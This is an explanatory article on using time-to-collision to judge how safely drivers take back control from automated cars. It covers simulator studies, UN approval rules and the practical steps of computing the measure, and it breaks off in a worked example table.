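# Time-to-collision after an automation handover: how it is used to judge takeovers, and where it misleads

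## Takeovers and time-to-collision: the basic ideas

Time-to-collision (TTC) is the time left before two road users would hit each other if both kept their present speed and path. Traffic researchers have used it since the early 1970s to identify near misses in ordinary traffic. Researchers studying automated cars later began using it to judge the safety of takeovers, in which a driver resumes control after the car has been driving itself. They usually find the lowest TTC during the takeover and treat a low value as a sign that the car came close to a crash.

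### One takeover from start to finish

*Take-over performance in evasive manoeuvres* (Happee, Gold and colleagues, 2017) reanalyses recordings of a typical case from a BMW driving simulator. A car drives itself along a three-lane highway at 120 km/h while the person in the driver's seat works on a visual task on a screen below the centre console. Two stationary vehicles with flashing warning lights appear in the car's lane, 233 m ahead. A high-pitched tone sounds and an icon in the instrument panel changes. This is the takeover request, the signal for the driver to take back control. The automation then switches off. The car slows by only about 1.4 km/h each second, so it will hit the vehicles unless the driver brakes or steers.

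The driver has to look up from the screen to the road, get both hands on the wheel, work out what is blocking the lane, and then brake, change lane or do both. Changing lane safely also takes a look in the mirror and over the shoulder, because someone who has not been watching the road does not know who is behind. In 2013 Gold, Damböck and colleagues, in *Take over!*, ran a similar test in which a car in front hid a crash until it swerved away at the moment of the takeover request. Drivers who changed lane often used the side mirror and the indicator, but only a minority checked the blind spot. The lane beside them was empty, but if it had not been, some of those lane changes could have ended in a crash.

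### Who has to watch the road

Whether it was acceptable for the driver to look at a screen depends on the kind of automation. The usual terms come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard with six levels, from no automation (Level 0) to full automation (Level 5). Takeover research mostly concerns the boundary between Levels 2 and 3.

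At Level 2, partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must supervise it constantly and be ready to take control "with or without warning" (Alliance for Automotive Innovation, *Levels of Automation*). At Level 3, conditional automation, the car does all of the driving under limited conditions. The driver may look away but, in the words of SAE International's (2021) chart of the levels, "when the feature requests, you must drive". Participants in *Examining the effects of emotional valence and arousal on takeover performance* (Du, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) followed the Level 3 rule. They could watch film clips until the request came, and then had 4 seconds to take over.

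The levels describe roles, and people do not always behave as their role suggests. A driver who ignores the road at Level 1 is still the driver. Conversely, one group in the data of Happee and colleagues counted as Level 3 but watched the road almost continually while doing a memory task that needed no screen. The level alone is therefore a poor guide to how ready a particular driver was.

The 120 km/h scenario is within the speed limit regulators now set for automated lane keeping systems. Amendments to UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2023, raised the maximum to 130 km/h, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021), a running record of the regulation's changes. The regulation's text, published by the UN commission UNECE, also requires the car to suspend any on-board display the driver has been using for other things as soon as it requests a takeover.

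### Time budget, takeover time, takeover quality

The time budget is the time from the takeover request to the collision that would happen if the driver did nothing. In the scenario above, it is 7 seconds. Researchers choose the time budget in an experiment, but on the road it depends on how far ahead the car's sensors can detect a hazard.

Takeover time runs from the request to the driver's first deliberate braking or steering action. Drivers can nudge the wheel just by taking hold of it, so studies need a threshold for what counts as deliberate. Gold and colleagues counted an action once the steering wheel had turned 2 degrees or the brake pedal had moved 10 percent of its travel. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, report that researchers generally use these limits. Some studies instead measure until the hands return to the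 wheel, which makes their times hard to compare with the rest. An earlier analysis by Zhang and colleagues, cited by Liang and colleagues, found that mean takeover times across studies averaged 2.72 s and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 s. At 120 km/h, a car covers about 91 m of the 233 m available in 2.72 s.

Takeover quality is how well the driver handles the car after taking over, as distinct from how fast the driver reacts. Drivers who react faster can handle the car worse. In the experiment by Gold and colleagues, drivers with a 5-second time budget first braked after 2.06 s on average, and drivers with 7 seconds after 3.10 s. The 5-second group did worse, with three of its 15 drivers coming to an unnecessary full stop or swerving onto the hard shoulder. Du and colleagues scored quality by the highest acceleration, the highest jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes) and the lowest TTC.

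Criticality is how close a situation comes to a crash, regardless of the cause. If a lorry cuts in sharply, the situation is critical even when the driver behind handles it perfectly.

### Why researchers need a stand-in for crashes

Counting crashes would be the most direct way to compare takeovers, but there are rarely enough to count. Davis, Hourdos and Xiong, in *Outline of a Causal Theory of Traffic Conflicts and Collisions*, note that even at busy urban intersections it can take several years of observation to get a usable estimate of the crash rate. Researchers therefore use surrogate safety measures, which are computed from near misses and stand in for crashes. Near misses happen much more often, so a short study can collect a useful number. Johnsson and Laureshyn (2022), in *Identification of evasive action in traffic interactions and conflicts*, call TTC the most frequently used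 measure of this kind.

Happee and colleagues analysed 243 evasive manoeuvres made in a simulator, 166 after automated driving and 77 by people who had been driving manually all along. Four ended in a collision with the obstacle, all after automated driving. If automation made no difference and the events were independent, all four would still fall in the automated group by chance a little more than one time in five. Their own test gave p = 0.3, which is far from significant. In two of the four collisions, the driver had already stopped safely but too close to the obstacle, and then hit it while trying to squeeze past at low speed in a simulated car with no reverse gear.

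Minimum TTC did differ, and was about a second lower for drivers who had been busy with the screen task than for manual drivers (p < 0.0001).

This only helps if crashes tend to increase when near misses do, which is not guaranteed. Davis and colleagues cite studies of road conflicts in which crash counts rose with the number of near misses in some cases, fell in others, and showed no relation in the rest.

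### Hayward's definition

Hayward (1972), in *Near-miss determination through use a scale of danger*, wanted an objective way to detect near misses and proposed time as the unit of the scale. TTC is the time two vehicles would need to collide "if they continue at their present speed and on the same path", in the wording that Happee and colleagues quote. As a formula:

TTC = gap ÷ closing speed

The gap is the distance between the front of the car and the thing ahead, and the closing speed is the speed at which that gap shrinks. A stationary obstacle makes this easy, because the closing speed is just the car's own speed. 120 km/h is 33.3 metres per second, so for the two distances in these experiments:

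- 233 m ÷ 33.3 m/s = 7.0 s
- 167 m ÷ 33.3 m/s = 5.0 s

If the object ahead were a lorry travelling at 80 km/h, the closing speed would be only 11.1 m/s, and the TTC at the same 233 m would be 21 s. If the lorry were pulling away, TTC would be undefined because the gap would never close.

The definition assumes that speed and path stay the same, but these are the first things a driver changes when taking over. Suppose the driver starts braking 2 seconds after the request, at a steady 4 m/s². Ignoring the slight slowing before that, the gap is then 166 m and the TTC is 5.0 s. But at this speed and rate of braking, the car stops in 139 m, 27 m short of the obstacle. The 5.0 s was still correct as the time to a crash if the driver did nothing more. Steering changes the path. At long range, a small turn of the wheel points the car past the obstacle, and on a strict reading of Hayward there is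 then no TTC, even though the whole car is still in the blocked lane.

Johnsson and Laureshyn argue that TTC can be fairly reliable up to the start of the evasive action, provided the prediction draws on how other road users normally move at that spot. They say any value computed after that point "cannot be trusted", because hardly any models exist of how people move in an emergency. They have junctions in mind, where both parties are moving and either may react. With a parked obstacle on a straight highway, only the driver's own braking and steering are uncertain, but in a takeover those are what the researcher wants to judge.

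### TTC at the request, at the first action, and at its lowest

TTC has a value at every instant of the approach, so "a TTC of 3 seconds" means little unless the reader knows which instant it refers to. Takeover studies use TTC at three different instants, and each value measures something different.

TTC at the takeover request depends on the situation, since the driver has not yet influenced it. If the car is travelling at constant speed, this TTC equals the time budget. Gold and colleagues varied it between conditions, setting it to 5 or 7 seconds.

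TTC at the driver's first action is the time left once the driver has reacted. It depends on the time budget and the takeover time, not on what the driver does afterwards. Road-safety researchers call it Time-to-Accident, a measure that Hydén proposed in 1977 and that became part of the Swedish method for studying traffic conflicts.

Minimum TTC is the lowest TTC between the takeover request and the end of the avoiding manoeuvre, and it is the TTC value that takeover studies report most often. Davis and colleagues describe the curve that Hayward drew, in which TTC falls as the vehicles approach, reaches its lowest point, and rises again after somebody brakes or swerves. Minimum TTC depends on the time budget, the driver's delay and the quality of the braking and steering, but readers cannot tell from it alone how much each contributed.

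Happee and colleagues report data that can be used to compare all three. Drivers with a 7-second budget all started at a TTC of 7.0 s. When braking began, the median TTC was 5.4 s for manual drivers and 5.1 s for those coming out of automation. The average minimum TTC, counted until the front of the car was fully in the new lane, was 2.9 s for manual drivers and 2.2 s after automation. The gap grew from 0.3 s to 0.7 s, but this is only suggestive, because the first figures are medians, the second are averages, and not every driver braked. However, the effect of automation on minimum TTC remained significant after the researchers corrected for the TTC at the moment of first action, so late reactions do not seem to explain all of it.

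Johnsson and Laureshyn make a decent case for using TTC at the first action rather than minimum TTC. When a driver starts to brake, a crash is still possible, so the event belongs to the same chain of events as a crash. Knowing that the lowest TTC was, say, 1.2 s means knowing that there was no crash, which makes it less clear why such events should predict crashes. They also cite an experiment in which Kruysse stopped videos of traffic conflicts at different stages. The opening phase gave observers enough to predict the final severity rating, and the later phases added hardly anything. They think minimum TTC prevailed for practical reasons, since the smallest number in a list is easier to find than the start of an evasive action in a video.

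In a simulator that practical obstacle mostly disappears, because the computer logs the pedal and the wheel. But TTC at the first action doesn't reflect anything that happens afterwards. It doesn't distinguish a driver who reacts after two seconds and changes lane smoothly from one who reacts just as quickly but nearly spins. Minimum TTC at least covers the right period for judging takeover quality.

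### How drivers see time-to-collision

Drivers may also be able to see TTC directly. The idea goes back to 1976, when Lee argued in *A Theory of Visual Control of Braking Based on Information about Time-to-Collision* that drivers could control their braking with visual information about TTC, without needing to know distance or speed. As a car approaches an object, the object's image grows, slowly at first and then very fast. TTC is the size of the image divided by the rate at which it grows.

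An object of width W at distance d takes up an angle of about W/d in the driver's view. At closing speed v, that angle grows at a rate of about Wv/d². Dividing the angle by its growth rate gives d/v, the gap divided by the closing speed, which is TTC. The width cancels, so the driver does not need to know how big the obstacle is. The inverse of this ratio, inverse TTC, rises as danger gets nearer.

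People need an obstacle's image to grow by about 0.17 degrees per second before they can estimate TTC reasonably well, and in a 7-second takeover it starts out growing more slowly than that. Happee and colleagues assumed an obstacle about 3 m wide. At 233 m it spans 0.7 degrees and grows by only 0.1 degrees per second. At 120 km/h the image reaches the needed rate when the car is about 184 m away, with 5.5 seconds left. So even a driver who looks up the instant the tone sounds has to wait about a second and a half before the image's growth is much help in judging TTC. With a 5-second budget, the image is already growing by 0.2 degrees per second when the request comes.

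## Where time-to-collision is used to judge a takeover

Most of the people who judge takeovers by TTC are researchers who use driving simulators. They want to know how early a car should ask for help, what the driver can safely do until then, or which control should end the automation. They put groups of drivers through the same emergency under different conditions, average each group's minimum TTC, and usually recommend the condition with the higher average. Approval authorities, who decide whether a manufacturer may sell a car that drives itself, also have to consider takeovers, but they mainly use other criteria.

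### How common the measure is

Many later studies borrowed from the 2013 experiment by Gold and colleagues, who wanted to find out how long before a hazard the takeover request has to come. They gave 32 drivers a time budget of either 5 or 7 seconds. They separately timed each driver's first glance away from the screen task, first hand movement, first look at the side mirror and first deliberate action. They judged the quality of the takeover by the highest acceleration, because a car becomes unstable as its tyres approach the limit of their grip. Drivers with 7 seconds steered more, relative to braking, than drivers with 5.

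Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, counted how often takeover studies used each measure. They searched seven databases for work from January 2009 to January 2020 and found 595 different papers. They kept the 71 that had people take over from Level 3 automation and reported at least one measure of time and one of quality. Seventeen of the 71 reported minimum TTC, and three reported TTC at a fixed point such as the driver's first action. The only quality measure reported more often than minimum TTC was variation in the car's position within its lane, in 19 papers. Seven papers counted collisions.

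The figure is only 17 out of 71 partly because many takeovers involve no obstacle. If the automation stops because the lane markings have run out, there is nothing to collide with, so some researchers instead use the time left before the car crosses the edge of its lane.

The papers that used TTC did not all compute it the same way. Cao and colleagues found the same inconsistency in takeover time, for which they list ten different end points. One study counted the driver as acting once the steering wheel had turned a quarter of a degree, and another waited for 10 degrees. The threshold also sets the moment at which TTC at the first action is measured. If a driver's wheel passes a quarter of a degree half a second before it passes 10 degrees, and the car's speed hardly changes in between, the two thresholds would give TTCs about half a second apart for the same driver.

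The review, too, describes TTC loosely, as the time remaining until the evasive manoeuvre ends with the car stopped or in another lane. Hayward's TTC does not depend on how long the lane change takes. So two papers that both report a minimum TTC of 2 s may not be describing equally close calls.

### Comparing conditions by minimum TTC

In another simulator study, published in 2016, Gold's group tested whether traffic in the neighbouring lanes makes takeovers worse. Half of the 72 drivers were young (average age 23) and half were older (average age 67). Each took over three times at 120 km/h, with 0, 10 or 20 vehicles per kilometre in the neighbouring lanes. A broken-down car appeared 233 m ahead at the moment of the takeover request, which gave a time budget of 7 seconds. The neighbouring cars were 100 m or 50 m apart, and the simulator placed the driver next to the middle of a gap, so a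 lane change was always possible.

With empty lanes, drivers took 2.57 s to act and their minimum TTC averaged 2.77 s. With 10 vehicles per kilometre, they took 3.42 s and the minimum TTC fell to 1.72 s. The results were similar with 20 vehicles per kilometre (3.51 s and 1.59 s). Drivers also braked harder at the middle density and swerved harder at the highest one, and more than about one in ten takeovers in traffic ended in a crash. The researchers concluded that a takeover request may not be appropriate in every traffic situation, and suggested that the car could brake by itself to give drivers more time.

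The crashes support the same conclusion as the minimum TTC here, so it looks sound. The averages need careful reading, though, because the researchers scored every crash as a TTC of zero. If one driver in ten scored zero, an average of 1.72 s means about 1.9 s among those who did not crash. A crash with a car in the next lane also counted as zero, although TTC was measured to the broken-down car. A driver who missed a neighbouring car by a few centimetres could therefore score well, while one who touched it scored zero. The researchers also excluded a 79-year-old who missed a takeover request altogether and had not responded after 5 seconds, when the experimenter stepped in, so what may have been the worst takeover of the experiment did not affect the averages.

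Half of the drivers also played Twenty Questions with the experimenter, to simulate a hands-free phone call. Minimum TTC was the only one of four measures that got worse with the game (p = 0.042). The combined test of all four showed no significant effect (p = 0.39), and the researchers called the game's effect minor. That seems right, because if the game had no effect and the measures were independent, at least one of the four would still come out below 0.05 almost one time in five.

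*Comparative safety analysis of take-over control mechanisms of conditionally automated vehicles* (Karimi, Barbin and colleagues, 2025) used minimum TTC to judge how the driver should switch the automation off. Thirty drivers rode in a simulated car that drove itself at 110 km/h. In each run they could take over in only one way, by pressing a pedal, pressing a button or turning the steering wheel. In the last run, two crashed vehicles blocked the lane on a curve and came into view 150 m ahead, giving the driver a time budget of 5 seconds. Each driver met the crash once, so ten drivers used each control in that scenario.

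Karimi and colleagues calculated time-to-collision only while the car was in the blocked lane, dividing its distance to the crashed vehicles by its speed. They took the smallest value and scored collisions as zero. The last column below gives the result without collisions, which is easy to calculate with ten drivers per group.

| Control | Average takeover time | Average minimum TTC | Collisions | Average minimum TTC without collisions |
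|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedals | 1.04 s | 3.07 s | 0 | 3.07 s |
| Steering wheel | 2.00 s | 1.81 s | 1 | 2.0 s |
| Button | 2.49 s | 1.35 s | 3 | 1.9 s |

They concluded that pedals give faster and safer takeovers and that the button is the riskiest control. The pedals' advantage is large and does not depend on how collisions are scored. The ranking of wheel and button is much less certain. The difference between them was not significant (p = 0.28), and it nearly disappears among drivers who avoided a crash. The ranking rests on three collisions against one, in groups of ten.

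A driver who takes over by braking is already slowing the car, whereas one who presses a button still has to brake or steer. Minimum TTC correctly reflects this advantage of the pedal. The takeover times in the table measure different things, however, because the button times end before the driver has begun any avoiding action. The drivers had no other task to distract them and traffic did not get in their way, so minimum TTC would probably be lower for someone looking up from a phone in a busy lane.

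### When TTC is the setting and not the result

Researchers also use TTC to describe how hard they made the test. For *The impact of N-back-induced mental workload and time budget on takeover performance*, Goodridge, Gonçalves and colleagues (2025) tested 37 drivers in a moving-base simulator at the University of Leeds. The car drove at Level 2, with the drivers' hands off the wheel, and followed another car at 70 mph (about 113 km/h) with a gap of 25 m. In the critical events, the car ahead began braking at the moment of the takeover request, at either 5.55 m/s², which the paper labels "TTC = 3 s", or 2 m/s², which it labels "TTC = 5 s".

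These labels are not TTC in Hayward's sense. At the moment of the request both cars have the same speed, so the gap is not closing and TTC is undefined. The 3 seconds come from asking when the gap would be gone if the car ahead kept braking and the driver did nothing:

- 25 m = ½ × 5.55 m/s² × t², so t = 3.0 s
- 25 m = ½ × 2 m/s² × t², so t = 5.0 s

These values are time budgets. Hayward's TTC would be much longer early on. One second into the harder braking, the closing speed is 5.55 m/s and the gap is 22.2 m, which gives a TTC of 4.0 s, although the collision is only 2 s away. Comparing the Leeds "3 s" with a minimum TTC of 3 s from another study therefore mixes a starting condition with an outcome, and the two are calculated with different formulas.

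Goodridge and colleagues judged the takeovers by how soon drivers braked, how hard they braked, and how steadily they drove for the next 30 seconds. With the shorter time budget, drivers braked slightly sooner (1.16 s against 1.28 s) and almost twice as hard (an average of 3.2 against 1.7 m/s²). Their position in the lane also varied more (0.36 m against 0.25 m). The car ahead partly forced the harder braking, so the unsteady steering afterwards is better evidence that the takeover itself went worse.

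In one of their two drives, the participants also did the 2-back memory task, recalling aloud the item from two places earlier in a list. The task had no consistent effect on how quickly or how hard they braked. The researchers suggest that braking for a car that looms ahead is so well practised that it takes little thought, and that manoeuvres that require more decisions, such as changing lane, may suffer more. The drop in minimum TTC with Twenty Questions, in a test where drivers could change lane, would fit that idea but is too weak to support it.

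Unlike the teams above, the Leeds team excluded collisions as invalid responses, along with events in which the driver already had hands on the wheel or reacted implausibly fast. This left 241 of a possible 296 critical events across 37 drivers, so the averages cover only events in which the driver avoided the car ahead. Collisions were presumably more common with the shorter time budget, in which case excluding them makes that condition look better than it was.

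### One measure among several

None of these studies relied on one number alone. Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, go further than most in keeping the measures apart. Their 57 drivers each took over nine times in a simulator at Delft University of Technology, at three traffic densities and with three levels of a memory task. The takeover request came 7 seconds before a collision site on a two-lane motorway, and 466 takeovers were usable. For each one, the researchers recorded four things between the request and the lane change:

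- the minimum TTC
- the largest steering wheel angle
- the highest acceleration
- the highest deceleration

They trained a machine-learning model to predict each of these measures separately instead of adding them up into a score. The model started with driver characteristics such as age, distance driven and driving style. They then added measures of how aware the driver was of the surroundings and of spare capacity, meaning how far the driver's ability exceeded the task's demands. Spare capacity improved the predictions of steering, acceleration and deceleration by 10 to 14 percent, and drivers with less spare capacity made more abrupt movements. Neither addition improved the predictions of minimum TTC.

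Liang, Kästle and colleagues conclude that basic driver characteristics largely determine minimum TTC. Their comparison supports the weaker claim that awareness and spare capacity add nothing once the model has those characteristics. The model was still off by about a second on a typical takeover, and it did not include traffic density, although drivers in the 2016 experiment lost about a second to traffic alone.

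Their results are still a good argument for reporting several measures. If minimum TTC and the smoothness of the driving depend on different things, a driver can do well on one and badly on the other. The paper even describes some inexperienced drivers whose abrupt takeovers produced a longer minimum TTC, and others whose cautious takeovers produced a shorter one. This conflicts with the usual reading, which Cao and colleagues also give, that a longer minimum TTC means a safer takeover. The pattern is possible because a driver who brakes hard at the first tone will keep a long TTC to the obstacle but put the driver behind at risk.

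### What approval rules ask for

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the United Nations' rules for approving automated lane keeping systems. It requires the takeover request, which it calls a "transition demand", to leave "sufficient time" for a safe return to manual driving, but gives no number of seconds. The manufacturer has to show the testing body that its system meets this requirement. Simulator studies that report minimum TTC could be part of that evidence, although the requirement does not mention TTC.

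The numbers in the handover rules concern what the car does while it waits for the driver. The system must keep driving during the transition. If the driver does not respond, it must step up the warning within 4 seconds, adding a vibration or similar signal that the driver can feel. After at least 10 seconds without a response, it begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, stopping the car with its hazard lights on and aiming to brake no harder than 4 m/s². It may start this sooner only if the car or the system has a severe failure.

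If the system knows in advance that it will have to stop driving, for example at a motorway exit, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before that point with no help from the driver. At 120 km/h that takes a good deal of road:

- 10 seconds of waiting at 33.3 m/s: 333 m
- braking to a stop at 4 m/s²: 139 m
- total: 472 m

This distance is about twice the 233 m that drivers had in the Munich experiments. The car may slow down while it waits, which would shorten the distance somewhat. For events the system cannot predict, such as a load falling off a lorry, it has to request a takeover as soon as it detects them, and there is no minimum time.

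The simulator studies therefore test a harsher situation than the regulation allows. In the 2016 experiment, the automation switched off after the request and the car kept moving towards the obstacle. A car approved under Regulation 157 must be able to stop by itself for a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane, at any speed at which the system may operate. Its driver should face the simulator's situation only after taking over and then handling it badly, or if something in the car fails.

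The regulation requires the system to check the driver both before and during a takeover. While the automation is driving, the system must monitor whether the driver is in the seat, belted and available to take over. It counts the driver as available only if it has detected at least two signs, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, in the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it gives a warning, and if the driver does not react within 15 seconds, it issues a takeover request. It also issues a request if the driver unbuckles or leaves the seat. During a transition, the system hands over when the driver steers, or brakes or accelerates while holding the wheel. It can also hand over when the driver takes hold of the wheel and the system confirms, for instance from gaze direction, that the driver is attentive. Pressing a pedal with no hand on the wheel would therefore not end the automation, although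 the pedal was the control that did best in the study by Karimi and colleagues.

The handover rules don't score how the driver controls the car after taking over, by TTC or any other measure. The regulation does contain a TTC condition, but it sets out when the automation must avoid a car that cuts in. The regulation's test for an imminent collision uses required deceleration instead of TTC, and depends on whether braking at less than 5 m/s² could still prevent the collision.

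On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle standards adopted Regulation 185, a broader regulation for automated driving systems that also covers cars with no driver. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, it was expected to take effect within about a month. However, it is still a draft in the formal notice (United Nations, 2026), and the six months that the countries concerned have to object had not ended by early December.

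The new regulation has separate rules for features that need a person ready to take over and those that do not. For the first kind, the system must check that the person is ready before handing over control, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary of the parallel global rules by the company AUTOCRYPT. If nobody responds, the car must bring itself to a safe state. An amendment to the parallel rules, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), sets a deceleration of 4 m/s² for this fallback, the same as in Regulation 157.

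None of these accounts gives a TTC value for the period after a handover. A fixed value would also fit poorly with the rules. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained at a March 2026 session that they depend more on the manufacturer's safety management, its documented safety argument and monitoring on the road than on strict pass-or-fail tests (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026). According to UN News, the system has to drive at least as well as a competent human driver. The accounts mention no corresponding standard for the person who takes over from it.

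## Computing time-to-collision from a recorded takeover

A recording of a takeover is a table of positions and speeds, with one row for every tenth or hundredth of a second. To get a minimum TTC from it, researchers choose the object the car might hit, measure the gap, compute the closing speed, smooth the signals, set a time window and take the lowest value. They also need a rule for handling crashes. Some of these choices can change the result by a second or more.

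### Choosing the object

Simulator studies usually compute TTC to the obstacle in the driver's own lane. This obstacle is the reason for the takeover, and every driver meets the same one. Happee and colleagues measured TTC only to this obstacle because they had too little data for other vehicles. Some of their drivers had traffic on both sides, at about 30 vehicles per kilometre.

When the car is following another vehicle, the object is the vehicle ahead. A simulator leaves no doubt about which vehicle that is, but on the road the car's sensors have to identify it, and the record can be wrong. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers from partly automated cars in everyday use. They checked 749 safety-critical cases by hand and found 97 in which the recorded vehicle ahead did not match the video, because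 it was missing from the data, appeared late or had values that did not fit. A very low TTC in road data, or no TTC where there should be one, is therefore worth checking against the video.

A driver who changes lanes also risks a collision with a vehicle in the new lane. Suppose a driver brakes to 80 km/h and moves over 30 m in front of a car doing 130 km/h. The closing speed is 13.9 m/s, so the car behind is 2.2 s from a collision, while TTC to the obstacle is no longer defined. Computing the TTC for the car behind requires a record of all the surrounding traffic and a rule for when a car in the next lane starts to count. Where the data allow it, reporting the two TTCs separately is better, because readers can't tell from the lower value alone which vehicle was involved.

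### Measuring the gap and the closing speed

The gap runs from the front bumper of the driver's car to the rear bumper of the vehicle ahead. Many recordings store only one point per vehicle. Thiemann, Treiber and Kesting (2008), in *Estimating Acceleration and Lane-Changing Dynamics Based on NGSIM Trajectory Data*, worked with camera recordings of Californian motorways that give the position of each front bumper, so they subtracted the length of the vehicle ahead:

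gap = position of the vehicle ahead − position of the driver's car − length of the vehicle ahead

If the recording stores the centre of each vehicle, the amount to subtract is half of each length.

If the two front bumpers are 10 m apart, the car ahead is 4 m long and the closing speed is 5 m/s, the gap is 6 m and the TTC is 1.2 s. Forgetting to subtract the car's length gives 2.0 s. At this closing speed the mistake always adds 0.8 s, which hardly matters when the TTC is 20 s but can hide a near miss.

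The closing speed is the driver's speed minus the speed of the vehicle ahead, both measured along the road. FAME's *Time to collision (TTC)* (2025), an entry in a European vocabulary for automated driving, has the same rule for vehicles in line with each other. Simulators log both speeds. With camera recordings, researchers have to work them out from positions, and this magnifies small errors. If position errors vary independently from frame to frame, the error in a speed computed from the frames before and after is

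speed error = position error ÷ (√2 × time between frames)

At ten frames per second, a typical position error of 5 cm makes each vehicle's speed off by about 0.35 m/s and the difference between two vehicles' speeds off by about 0.5 m/s.

### Smoothing

Smoothing replaces each value with a weighted average of its neighbours. In the raw camera data, Thiemann and colleagues found a driver who seemed to switch between hard acceleration and hard braking several times a second. They used smoothing widths of 0.5 s for positions, 1 s for speeds and 4 s for accelerations, because each differentiation adds noise. They smoothed after computing the speeds and accelerations, because smoothing first biased the speeds near the start and end of each recording, where there are fewer neighbours to average. If a takeover recording starts at the request, the analysis begins at one of these unreliable ends, so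 it is safer to smooth the full recording and cut it afterwards.

Too much smoothing flattens important events such as emergency braking, which may last only two or three seconds and which a 4-second width would spread over a much longer period. Wang and Zhou smoothed for only 0.2 s when computing quantities such as jerk. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Lane Departure Collisions Protocol* (2024), which sets out track tests for rating new cars, filters acceleration but leaves position and speed unfiltered. It requires at least 100 samples per second, with positions accurate to 3 cm and speeds to 0.1 km/h, so there is little noise to remove. TTC from a simulator usually needs no smoothing either, since the computer generates the positions and speeds.

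### Setting the window and taking the minimum

Researchers usually compute time-to-collision from the takeover request until the evasive manoeuvre ends, according to Cao and colleagues. If the driver steers around the obstacle, researchers also need a rule for when the car counts as past it.

A window of fixed length is simpler, but it can end before TTC reaches its minimum. In the 233 m scenario at 120 km/h, a driver who did nothing for 5 seconds would be 66 m from the obstacle with a TTC of 2.0 s. The minimum TTC in a 5-second window would be 2.0 s whether the driver then swerved in time or crashed.

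Closing the measurement window when the car stops can miss a later collision. This rule would have counted two of the four collisions that Happee and colleagues recorded as successful takeovers, because those drivers stopped safely before they tried to squeeze past the obstacle. Happee and colleagues kept recording until 120 m beyond the obstacle, or until the driver switched the automation back on, which happened 130 m beyond it on average. They excluded drivers who switched it back on before passing the obstacle, since the automation was then driving for part of the manoeuvre.

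The minimum TTC is easy to compute, but one bad frame can determine it, so it is better to keep the minimum and check the frames around it. Unless another vehicle has just cut in, a real minimum has similar values on either side. Some analysts of road video use the 15th percentile of the TTC values instead, which protects against stray errors. In a takeover, this could miss the danger altogether, because it ignores the lowest 15 percent of values, or about one second of a 7-second window.

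Studies usually record a crash as a TTC of zero, which is the value at the moment the car hits something ahead of it. A scrape at walking pace then scores the same as an impact at 100 km/h. The zeros also lower the average, so a study should report the number of crashes separately, along with the average TTC for takeovers that didn't end in a crash.

### When the gap is not shrinking

If both vehicles travel at the same speed, the TTC formula divides by zero. If the vehicle ahead is faster, the result is negative and meaningless. These cases seldom matter with a parked obstacle, but they are very common behind a moving vehicle.

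*Modeling driver's evasive behavior during safety-critical lane changes* (2022) sets TTC to infinity whenever the gap is not closing. In *Criticality Metrics*, an online catalogue of such measures, Westhofen and colleagues (2026) also set it to infinity when they predict no collision. Wang and Zhou compute TTC only while the gap is closing, and keep only values between 0.1 and 90 s. Any of these rules works for finding one driver's minimum TTC, but none gives a sensible average.

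The average TTC of a group of drivers can fall when one of them becomes safer. Suppose that at the same moment after a takeover, two drivers have TTCs of 4 s and 6 s, and a third has a gap of 20 m and is closing at only 0.5 m/s, which gives 40 s. The average is 16.7 s. A moment later the third driver matches the speed of the car ahead and no longer has a finite TTC, while the other two TTCs are unchanged. If the researchers leave out the missing value, the average drops to 5 s, and the group seems to be in much more danger. If they enter infinity, the average is infinite. Averages of minimum TTC have the same flaw, because a driver whose gap never shrinks has no minimum and drops out of the group.

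### Inverse time-to-collision

The remedy is to average the inverse:

inverse TTC = closing speed ÷ gap

Inverse TTC (1/TTC) is zero when the gap is not shrinking. A TTC of 10 s becomes 0.1 per second and a TTC of 2 s becomes 0.5. The three drivers start at 0.25, 0.167 and 0.025, an average of 0.147. When the third driver's value falls to zero, the average falls slightly, as it should, to 0.139.

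Inverse TTC also copes better with noise. Suppose the gap is 20 m and the closing speed is 1 m/s, with an error of 0.5 m/s either way, as in the camera example above:

- TTC: 20 ÷ 1.5 = 13 s to 20 ÷ 0.5 = 40 s
- inverse TTC: 0.5 ÷ 20 = 0.025 to 1.5 ÷ 20 = 0.075 per second

The true TTC is 20 s, and the true inverse TTC is 0.05 per second. The same error in closing speed spreads TTC over 27 seconds but keeps inverse TTC near the bottom of its scale, where nobody is in danger. If the closing speed were 10 m/s, inverse TTC would run from 0.475 to 0.525 per second, a range of the same width. An error in speed shifts inverse TTC by the error divided by the gap, however fast the gap is closing.

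At short distances, inverse TTC is very sensitive to errors in the gap. Thiemann and colleagues therefore discarded gaps under 1 m and left inverse TTC values above 1 per second out of their statistics. That cutoff is reasonable for ordinary traffic, where many such values come from tracking errors. In a takeover study, it would remove every TTC under one second, and those are the near misses the researchers are looking for.

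A crash has a TTC of zero, so its inverse TTC is infinite. Researchers who average inverse TTC therefore have to report crashes separately or set an upper limit on the value. For a single driver, it makes no difference whether they use TTC or inverse TTC, because the minimum TTC and the highest inverse TTC occur at the same instant.

### Adding up danger over time

Minimum TTC describes one instant. In 2001 Minderhoud and Bovy proposed two measures that cover a whole drive. Time-exposed TTC is the total time during which TTC is below a chosen threshold. Time-integrated TTC also accounts for how far below the threshold it is. For each reading below the threshold, the analyst subtracts the TTC from the threshold and multiplies the difference by the time between readings, then adds up the results. *Advances and Applications of Computer Vision Techniques in Vehicle Trajectory Generation* (2023)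 states that the time between readings can be the interval between video frames.

Here are two invented drivers, with a threshold of 3 s and a reading every half second:

| | Driver A | Driver B |
|---|---|---|
| TTC readings (s) | 4, 2.5, 1.5, 2.5, 4 | 4, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 4 |
| Minimum TTC | 1.5 s | 2.5 s |
| Time-exposed TTC | 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 s | 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 s |
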